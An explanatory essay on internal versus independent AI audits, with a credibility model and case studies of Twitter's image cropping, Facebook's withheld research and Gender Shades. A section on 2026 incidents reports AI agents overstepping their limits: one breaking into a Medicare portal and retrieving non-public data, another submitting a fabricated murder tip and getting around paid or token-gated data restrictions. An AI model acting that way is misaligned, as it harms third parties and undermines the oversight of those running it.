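# Internal and Independent Audits of AI Systems: Which Are More Credible, and Which the Public Prefers

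## What an AI audit is and what makes one credible

An AI audit checks an AI system against a set of criteria and produces findings that people can act on. Employers use AI to sort job applicants, lenders use it to decide on loans, and hospitals use it to read scans. The people affected can seldom inspect the software themselves, so they have to rely on someone else to check it. The auditor may be an employee of the company that built the system, a firm the company hired, or a journalist or academic with no tie to the company. Insiders can examine nearly everything but may keep their findings private, while outsiders are freer to speak but often see very little of the system.

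For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations doing this work, collected survey answers from 152 people and interviewed ten. They define an auditor as one who evaluates an automated system by specific criteria and gives findings and recommendations to the audited company, the public, or another body such as a regulator. An audit can therefore meet this definition even if only the company sees the results.

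An audit's criteria can come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own published principles. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition from the engineering body IEEE, which calls an audit "an independent evaluation of conformance" to rules, standards and plans. The paper applies this definition to employees auditing their own company's products, so "independent" there can mean little more than independent of the team that built the product.

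### Three kinds of auditor

Costanza-Chock and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the audited company. First-party, or internal, auditors are the company's own employees. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Twitter all had internal AI audit teams by 2022. Second-party, or contracted, auditors are outside firms or researchers the company hires. Third-party, or independent, auditors have no contractual relationship with the company. A much-cited example of an independent audit is the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of a score that predicted which criminal defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. "External audit" covers any audit by people outside the company, hired or not.

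*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same labels differently. It reserves "second-party" for a contractual counterparty, such as a government agency checking software it is buying, and "third-party" for ostensibly independent auditors whom somebody engages for the task. One of its third-party examples is a 2018 human-rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation. Under Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definitions, that would be a second-party audit, since Facebook hired the auditor. Costanza-Chock and colleagues treat ProPublica's work as a model third-party audit, but it falls outside what Raji, Xu and colleagues think people conventionally call an audit. Deborah Raji is an author of both papers, which appeared in the same year.

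A company's claim to have had a "third-party audit" can therefore be true under one usage and misleading under the other. Raji, Xu and colleagues advise looking past the label to who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standards apply, and what has to happen to the findings.

In corporate governance, "internal audit" has the stricter meaning of a function that reports directly to the board and is supposed to have unrestricted access to company information. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, might set one up. They saw little evidence that checks at these companies at the time went beyond narrow technical matters to cover governance and organisational controls. Many of the big technology companies put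 their auditors in research teams inside engineering departments, which don't report directly to the board.

### What insiders see and what outsiders hear

Critics of external audits mostly object that auditors have too little access. Raji, Smart and colleagues point out that outsiders can typically only send a system inputs and look at its outputs. They do not get the training data or the intermediate versions of the model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. They also tend to arrive after the product has gone on sale and harmed people. Employees can examine a system while their colleagues are still building it, trace a fault to its cause, and argue for dropping the product before anybody uses it.

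But those employees report mainly to other people in the company. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, present this as an opportunity because it lets auditors press for changes in how the company builds its systems. It looks less attractive to outsiders. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, companies do not usually publish the results of internal audits, and outsiders have little means of learning whether anybody followed the recommendations. One of the few exceptions they cite is Amazon, which made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

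Their survey measured both sides of the trade-off. None of the internal auditors said they lacked necessary access to data or to technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of independent ones. However, half of the independent auditors said they always disclosed their results, while about 30% of internal and contracted auditors could disclose theirs half of the time or less. The groups were tiny (12 internal, 16 contracted and 11 independent auditors), so these percentages can indicate the direction of a difference but not its size. Even so, it is striking that contracted auditors reported access problems about as often as independent auditors, who had no contract.

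Every kind of auditor has trouble getting companies to act on recommendations. Four in five auditors in the survey had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 65% had no commitment from the company to deal with problems within a set time.

In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021), Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues favour independent auditors, though they would also keep routine yearly internal audits. Their model is financial accounting, where, except in cases of fraud, investors trust reports that independent auditors have examined. They want auditors to check AI systems against yes-or-no rules, and they want the systems to keep logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, that can be examined after a failure. An auditor who wrongly passed a dangerous system would damage their own reputation and might eventually lose their licence. How well the comparison with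 accounting holds depends partly on who pays the auditor.

People's views on who should audit AI systems tend to match their role in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI companies, holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would stand to gain work from the audits they recommend. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look for a test of credibility that does not depend on whether the auditor is called internal or independent.

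### Discovery times disclosure

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of an accounting audit as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In an AI audit, the equivalent of a breach is a serious flaw. If d (discovery) is the probability that the auditor finds a flaw when there is one, and r (disclosure) is the probability that people outside the company then hear about it, the joint probability is d multiplied by r.

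Because the two factors are multiplied, the score can never be higher than the lower of the two. An auditor who finds every problem but publishes nothing scores zero, and so does one who finds nothing, however willing they are to publish.

What an outsider wants to know is how much doubt should remain once a clean report comes out. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, worked this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They assumed that auditors raise no false alarms, on the ground that an auditor who sees signs of an error will keep testing and eventually learn that nothing was wrong. Their version has a single figure for the power of the auditor's tests. Put dr in its place, write p for the chance of a serious flaw before the audit, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

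p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that a system is flawed but gets a clean report. The denominator adds the chance that the system is sound, because a sound system always gets a clean report.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw, so p is 0.2. An internal auditor with full access to the company finds 90% of the flaws, but only 40% of those findings reach the public. An outside auditor with little access finds 45% of the flaws and discloses 90% of those. Outside auditors with deep access, such as to code, training data, internal test results and staff, find 85% and also disclose 90% of what they find.

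| Auditor | d | r | Flaws found and disclosed, of 200 | Flawed systems with a clean report | All clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 72 | 128 | 928 | 13.8% |
| Outsider, little access | 0.45 | 0.9 | 81 | 119 | 919 | 12.9% |
| Outsider, deep access | 0.85 | 0.9 | 153 | 47 | 847 | 5.5% |

The internal auditor is twice as good at finding flaws as the outsider with little access, but its report informs the public slightly less well than the outsider's. Both reports reduce doubt only modestly, from 20% to about 13%, while a report from the outsider with deep access reduces it to 5.5%.

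Neither kind of auditor is more credible by definition, though. Even if the internal auditor were infallible (d = 1), the remaining doubt would be 13.0%, because findings might still not be disclosed. If d stayed at 0.9 but r rose to 0.9, for example through a binding promise to publish all findings, the doubt would fall to 4.5%, lower than for the outsider with deep access. Raising the internal auditor's r only from 0.4 to 0.46 would reverse the ranking of the first two rows.

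An internal audit's credibility also depends on who is reading it. For the public, r is the chance that a finding is disclosed outside the company. For the board, it is the chance that a finding reaches the directors, which ought to be high in the set-up that Gomez and colleagues describe. If r were 0.95 for the board, the same internal audit would leave directors with a doubt of 3.5%, compared with 13.8% for the public. Directors can therefore reasonably rely on an internal audit that gives their customers little assurance.

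The arrangement in the last row of the table is rare. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments are still based on public information and publicly available products. They propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best current practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Deep access also adds risk. Gomez and colleagues note that the technical information that improves an audit also makes a leak more harmful, which is one argument for keeping auditors in-house.

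### The doubt that was there before

The formula's third term, p, is the share of systems that are flawed, which no auditor controls. If that share were half instead of a fifth, a system would still have a 39% chance of being flawed after a clean report from the internal auditor, and a 19% chance after one from the outsider with deep access. If only 2% of systems were flawed, the chance after the internal auditor's clean report would be just 1.3%, but it would have been only 2% before the audit. Simunic and Stein therefore distinguish two kinds of credibility. The auditor's credibility depends on the power of the tests, while the combined credibility of the company's statements and the audit also depends on the company.

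The accounting literature has two leading definitions of audit quality, which differ on much the same point. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) compares DeAngelo's definition with that of *A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014), under which a better audit gives greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. DeFond and Zhang accept that this makes audit quality depend partly on the audited firm's own character and systems.

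Assessments of auditors can depend on whether they measure the quality of the work or the accuracy of the conclusions. The US regulator that inspects company auditors found deficiencies in 46% of the audits it looked at, a rate its chair called unacceptable. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) examined whether auditors' opinions had turned out to be right, and found their accuracy "extraordinarily high". Both findings can be true, because even careless audits produce many correct opinions when most companies' books are already in order.

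Rajgopal and colleagues studied accounting audits using 141 enforcement releases by the US securities regulator and 153 investor lawsuits, each containing specific allegations about what an auditor did wrong. AI auditing has no record on that scale, so estimates of d and r for AI audits have to come from individual cases. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their methods or results, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results.

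### What the formula leaves out

Auditors look for the kinds of flaw they were asked to find, and d is the chance of finding a flaw of that kind. The face-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it credited to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji, Xu and colleagues observe that this did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces. They argue that internal auditors drift towards whatever is easy to measure and towards the concerns of regulators and customers, such as the police forces for which a company makes software.

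Independent auditors can also miss problems they don't think to test for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body with no product to sell, regularly tested face-recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Access and good intentions raise d only if the auditor has the skill to find a problem and thinks to look for it.

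Audit findings can also go out of date, because a company can change its model, or the software around it, the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

The formula measures what outsiders learn from an audit but leaves out any flaws the company fixes. In the table, the internal auditor finds 108 flaws that the public never hears about. If the company quietly fixes half of them, the number of flawed systems behind a clean report drops from 128 to 74, and the true chance of a flaw drops from 13.8% to 8.0%. Users are then safer, but they have no good reason to feel safer because nobody outside the company can see the repairs. This gain in safety is the best argument for internal audits that stay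 secret, but it doesn't make them more credible.

Finally, the formula assumes that every audit ends in a public report, and that a company hides a flaw by publishing a clean one. A company may prefer to publish nothing. If the internal auditor in the table gave a clean report only after finding no flaw, a clean report would be strong evidence, with a remaining doubt of 2.4%. A missing report would then suggest a flaw, but outsiders could draw that conclusion only if they knew an audit had taken place, and they can't distinguish an unannounced audit from no audit.

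### Deserved belief, actual belief and stated preference

Credibility, as discussed so far, is the belief an audit deserves. How much people actually believe an audit is a separate matter, and DeAngelo's definition blurs the two. In the original wording, which Simunic and Stein quote, the joint probability is "market assessed", meaning as investors estimate it. They give a hypothetical case in which investors get it wrong. A company's accounts have a 50% chance of containing a serious error. Investors think the auditor's tests catch 99% of such errors, so after a clean report they expect a 1% risk that the accounts contain one. But the auditor has skimped and catches only 90%, so the real risk is 9%.

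Investors make this mistake because they cannot watch the audit. Simunic and Stein argue that publishing the auditor's methods would not solve this, since readers cannot tell whether the auditor followed them. Investors rely on the auditor's name instead. Even people who know the subject disagree about what to look for. Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) asked investors and audit professionals about audit quality, in the context of what accountants call an expectations gap. According to Rajgopal and colleagues' summary of the answers, individual investors look for a competent auditor, while the professionals look for compliance with auditing standards.

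End-users, the laypeople who use an AI system or live with its decisions, have less to go on than investors do. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, state that the general public does not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. This is plausible, but they take it from earlier literature and did not measure it themselves. Costanza-Chock and colleagues offer limited evidence from specialists, whom they asked to name the best auditors in the field. Every individual named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. Publishing may have earned these auditors their standing, but respondents also could not judge audits they had never seen.

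People's stated preferences about audits can differ from what they trust. Someone may tell a pollster that only an independent body should check AI, then trust a product because it comes from a familiar company. Others may want independent audits but disbelieve the results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) drew a related distinction between trustworthiness, which is a property of the system or institution, and trust, which also depends on the person and the circumstances. They noted that academics had argued at length over internal and external audits, and that the question of which kind end-users prefer "remains to be investigated".

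## An internal audit that was published: Twitter's image cropping

Companies publish few of their internal audits, but Twitter published one of its photo-cropping software. Employees released their measurements and code in 2021, and the company then paid outsiders to look for problems the employees had missed. Before the audit, Twitter had relied on a smaller, unpublished test that had found nothing wrong.

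### How an internal audit runs

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues argue for internal audits and propose that companies complete five stages before launching a product: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented projects, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile.

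In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. They read the product team's requirements and write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's likely social effects, but do little work with the software itself. Raji and colleagues want outside experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, because engineers often cannot see their own assumptions.

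During mapping, the auditors find out who built each part, interview those people and read the records of earlier versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. The child-abuse tool could break up a family by raising a false alarm, or leave a child in danger by missing a real case. The photo booth could shut out autistic customers, or people whose culture has different norms about smiling.

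Next, the auditors collect the project's documents ("artifacts") and check them against a list. Two of these are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes how the data was gathered. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the engineers write it. The photo booth's datasheet shows that 78% of the faces in its data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors have a reason to test the product on older faces.

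Most of the testing starts only then. Auditors feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a repair plan with the engineers. The photo-booth team might retrain its model on more varied faces, while the child-abuse project might end at this stage. All the paperwork goes into a file modelled on the one medical device makers must keep, so that somebody can later reconstruct who decided what.

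An outsider with black-box access can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. Without interviews or design records, they could attempt only part of the testing stage.

The procedure still leaves much for the company to decide. Raji and colleagues do not cover how to choose which products to audit, and they give no general standard for how close to equal treatment is close enough. They also concede that internal auditors share the company's interests and can end up doing "reputation management".

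### The complaint and the earlier test

Twitter began cropping photographs automatically in January 2018, and by 2021 it had about 200 million daily users, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). The software used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored each point in a new picture for "saliency", meaning how likely people were to look there first, and the software cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point.

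On Friday 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, posted that the software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users tested it on their own pictures over the weekend, and the most popular of their posts drew hundreds of thousands of likes and shares.

Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), disclosing that it had tested the software for bias before launch. Staff had put two faces into one image and recorded which face had the highest score. They did this 200 times for each pairing of groups, such as white and Black people or men and women, and found no racial or gender bias. The company called its failure to publish the test an oversight. It was running further tests and promised to share the findings.

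The early test was probably too small. With 200 trials, chance can easily move the result seven percentage points either side of 50%. Twitter's staff later found that the software chose white people over Black people 54% of the time. If that was also the true rate in the first test, the test had only about a one in five chance of producing a statistically significant result. For the larger gap later found between women and men, the chance was about three in five. These figures are rough because the later study used different photographs. Even so, people with complete access to the software had a poor chance of discovering the racial gap, and nobody outside the company could point this out because they had not seen the test.

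### What the staff measured

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to Twitter's ethics team, META (Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability). Mishra came from a team that improves the company's models, so the audit was not fully separate from engineering.

They collected photographs of celebrities whose gender and ethnic group appear in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For every two groups, they drew 10,000 random pairs of photographs, one from each group, placed each pair side by side in a single image and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. Twitter published the results on 19 May 2021 in *Sharing learnings about our image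 cropping algorithm*, with a link to the code.

| Groups compared | How often the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point for each pairing of two groups. That margin accounts for chance in drawing photographs from their collection, but not for the choice of the collection itself. Only 213 of the photographs showed white women, so a different collection might have given somewhat different gaps.

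The employees could also look at the scores behind the crops. When they scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and among men the model now favoured Black faces. One possible reason is contrast, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Yee and colleagues call this speculative, but it would explain why a methodical test from outside the company got the opposite result to Twitter's own. A Twitter user had run 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the software favoured Black people.

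Users had also complained that the software sometimes cropped photographs of women to their bodies. The staff checked 100 photographs of each gender and found that no more than three crops in each group missed the head, usually because the software had selected something like the number on a sports shirt. They were still concerned, because somebody who sees a picture of a woman without her head does not know that a shirt number caused the crop. They also argued that a model could treat every group equally and still take away people's choice about how to present themselves. They recommended dropping automatic cropping wherever possible.

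The dates suggest that the complaints did more than the audit to get Twitter to stop using the algorithm, although Gizmodo (2022) credits the ethics team's findings. Twitter said on 1 October 2020 that it would rely less on automatic cropping, before the staff collected the audit's photographs in November. The company began testing uncropped photographs in March 2021 and introduced them for everyone in May, the same month it published the audit. The audit may have influenced how far the change went, and it gave the public measurements in place of anecdotes.

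### What outsiders added

Yee told Tech Brew that the study was "pretty limited in scope", with race reduced to Black and white. In 2021 Twitter invited outsiders to look further. Security teams have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report software flaws, and Twitter (2021) announced what it called the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. It shared the model and the cropping code, accepted entries from 30 July to 6 August, and offered prizes of $500 to $3,500. One of the four judges was Twitter's head of security, and the other three came from outside the company.

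Twitter received around thirty entries. Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for showing that the model preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it seldom chose people in wheelchairs, that it favoured emojis with lighter skin, and that in memes it was more likely to show English text than Arabic. The staff study had tested only for skin colour among these, and only through racial categories. Twitter's employees had spent four months on their investigation, while the outsiders had about a week. The outsiders brought a wider range of ideas about what might be wrong, and they could test them because Twitter had given them the code.

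Twitter still influenced what they looked for, because its scoring rules gave more points for problems that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock, whose survey of auditors appeared the following year, objected that this discouraged work on harms to small groups, such as trans people.

Twitter also published research on the more sensitive subject of political bias. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that the company found its algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. According to Fortune (2023), the ethics team was working on new research into political bias when Twitter cut the team in November 2022, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. One of the team's researchers wrote that the company had let go of everyone on the team except one person.

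### Findings that Facebook kept inside

In July 2020, two months before the complaints about Twitter, NBC News reported that Facebook had suppressed research by its staff. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram's Racist Algorithm*, the report drew on eight current and former employees, who spoke anonymously. In mid-2019, researchers had studied proposed new rules for the system that automatically removes accounts on Instagram, which Facebook owns. They found that the rules would disable accounts about 50% more often when users' activity suggested they were Black than when it suggested they were white.

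The researchers expected managers to drop the new rules. Instead, managers told them not to share the findings with co-workers and to stop researching racial bias in the removal system, according to extracts from NBC's report in Slashdot's *Facebook Ignored Racial Bias Research, Employees Say*. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules and did not let the researchers test it.

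Business Insider reported that Facebook called the researchers' method flawed. That could be true, because the researchers inferred race from people's behaviour on the site, which must sometimes give the wrong answer. The published accounts don't give enough detail for an outsider to tell how much this mattered. But a flawed method is a reason to run a better test, and according to the employees, managers ruled that out. Twitter's study had weaknesses too, but readers can identify them because the method is public.

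Secrecy of this kind can also weaken external audits. In 2018 Facebook hired outside auditors to examine its record on civil rights. The Press Herald calls them independent, although Facebook had contracted them. The auditors later said the company had not told them the details of internal research showing that its algorithms disproportionately harmed minorities. A Facebook spokesman quoted by IBW21 said the company had approached the audit with "transparency and openness". He also defended its decision to adopt only parts of an internal project on hate speech, saying the full version would have removed fewer attacks on some other groups. The auditors could not assess that decision without seeing the research.

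### Late disclosures in 2026

AI companies now publish more about their own systems' failures, but the people affected can still wait months to hear about them. Two cases from 2026 involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as on websites. The companies' reports investigated specific incidents and did not check a system against criteria set in advance, as an audit would, but they are still evidence of how quickly companies disclose what they find.

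The first incident took place on 19 June, Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the government agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after documenting it. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

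The government caused some of the remaining delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government had made the breach public by 24 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie (2026).

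The second case began on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a made-up tip on a Philadelphia site that collects information about unsolved murders. Anthropic discovered this within about two months. The police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

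Anthropic told the public on 9 October, when it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), separately from the risk reports it issues every few months. The report describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

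Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names readers can do little to check the company's judgement and mostly have to take its summary on trust. Anthropic had given outsiders more to examine after some more serious cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year, when it released a transcript of the model's actions so that others could build on its analysis.

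The discovery-times-disclosure formula leaves out delay, so a flaw disclosed after three months counts the same as one disclosed the next day. The delay mattered to the agency running the Medicare portal, which for those three months did not know about a security hole that OpenAI's agent had already used.

### Publication and goodwill

Twitter's flaw was unusually easy to see because anyone with an account could upload two faces and look at the result. The company could not plausibly deny that there was something to investigate. An Instagram user who loses an account sees only their own case, and comparing Black and white users requires data that Facebook holds. This difference probably explains much of why Twitter's findings came out officially and Facebook's came out through anonymous employees.

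Before it had the new results, Twitter promised to publish them. This also mattered, because a company that waits for the results can publish only the good ones. The problem was also fairly easy to fix, since Twitter could show the whole photograph. Instagram could not stop removing abusive accounts altogether, so a finding of bias there would have been harder to act on.

The bounty still needed several approvals. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the ethics team, first persuaded the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, and then met the chief executive, Jack Dorsey. The team also had to satisfy the company's lawyers, security staff and marketers, and find a budget. Trade secrets were less of a worry because the cropping code was already public. US law did not require Twitter to do any of this, as Tech Brew pointed out. The company had described the bounty as a one-off, and most headlines about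 it concerned racism and other prejudice in Twitter's software, which would not have encouraged other companies to copy it.

Public pressure got Twitter to investigate and to change the product. Executives chose to release the code, pay outsiders to criticise it and keep a team to do such work, and their successors could reverse those choices. OpenAI and Anthropic had even more discretion over their agents, because they held the records of what the agents had done. In the Medicare case, though, some disclosure did not depend on the company. The detailed timeline comes from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November after a senator asked for them.

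## Outside auditors without access: the tests of face-analysis software

Outsiders can test an AI product without the company's permission if the product is on sale. In 2017 two researchers tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They had only black-box access, meaning they could submit photographs and record the answers but could not inspect the software itself. Three companies' products made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. All three companies released better versions within about six months of receiving the results.

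### Four groups of faces

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini was building an art installation that followed people's head movements when she discovered by accident that its commercial software worked poorly on her team's darker-skinned members, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) told the US Congress that one program had failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

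Existing collections of photographs were unsuitable for a proper test because they consisted mostly of light-skinned people. In one that the US government had published, dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the subjects. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, choosing countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin-cancer risk. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Dividing the photographs by skin type and gender gave four groups, each with between 21% and 30% of the total.

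In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company also known as Megvii. The table shows how often each product gave the wrong gender.

| Company | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
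| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only its overall accuracy could have advertised a figure between 88% and 94%. MIT News reports that for women with the darkest skin type, two of the products were wrong about 46% of the time, little better than guessing.

The gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the collection had about 270 darker women, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Differences in photo quality were a more serious possibility, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both lighter and darker people. In that group, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else.

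The researchers could not find out why. The cause might have been dark skin itself, or face shapes and ways of presenting gender that were rare in the photographs the companies had trained on. None of the companies disclosed which photographs they had used.

By the time the paper appeared, one of the auditors, Timnit Gebru, had joined Microsoft, whose product did best, although she had done the work as a student at Stanford. This slightly weakens the audit's independence, but the paper gives enough detail for others to check the result by repeating the test.

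### The follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and the published version named all three. This procedure resembles one in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a product warn its maker privately and publish the flaw after a set period.

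Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then measured what had changed. On 21 August 2018 they ran the same portraits through the latest products of the three companies named in the first audit and of two it had left out, Amazon and Kairos. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small American company, because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

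| Company | Named in the first audit | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

Amazon's product misclassified about 85 of the darker women and Microsoft's about four. Amazon's and Kairos's products made no mistakes on lighter men. The named companies had improved most on the group where they had done worst, and their overall accuracy had also risen.

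### Amazon's objections

Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, replied the day after the results came out, in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It objected that guessing gender is "facial analysis", a different feature from the "facial recognition" that police use to match one face with another. It said that users should consider the software's confidence score for each answer, and that police should accept only matches with at least 99% confidence. It also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software, which Amazon had significantly improved in November.

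Amazon cited two internal tests. In one, it classified the gender of more than 12,000 people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the other, it compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99% confidence.

*Note to Press* (2019), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, sided with Amazon and said facial analysis and facial recognition were very different. A group of prominent AI researchers disputed Amazon's arguments in an open letter and asked the company to stop selling Rekognition to police, as VentureBeat reported in *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis*.

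Buolamwini answered Amazon point by point, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search. She also argued that the software may give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Customers may keep using old versions, she said, and she asked Amazon how many had switched. She added that Amazon had not published enough about the photographs in its internal tests for anyone to assess those tests.

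Amazon was right that a mistake about gender is not a false match, and nobody can calculate the risk of wrongful arrest from these error rates. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology later found that false match rates also differed between groups. The 99% confidence rule also mattered less in practice than Amazon suggested. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition told Gizmodo that it did not set a confidence threshold, though it later added that it used the software only for leads.

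Confidence thresholds can also make a product look more accurate than it is. IBM ran its own version of the first audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. They traced the difference to IBM's decision to count only answers given with more than 99% confidence. In 2017, IBM's confidence scores were close to the maximum for lighter faces but went as low as about 75% for darker women. A strict threshold would therefore exclude more of the darker women's photographs, starting with the hardest. The score would improve without any improvement in the software, and more of these women would get no answer.

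Amazon's internal tests might have been sound, but sorting people by ethnicity can hide differences by skin tone, since people who call themselves African American have a wide range of skin tones. The matching test, as Amazon described it, counted false matches but not missed ones, and a strict threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Outsiders could repeat the researchers' test and argue about it, but could only decide whether to believe Amazon about its own tests.

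### Did the publicity cause the improvements?

The order of events suggests that it did, and so does the gap between the companies the first audit named and those it didn't. But, as Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge, they had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, so they could compare only where the two groups ended up, not how much each had improved.

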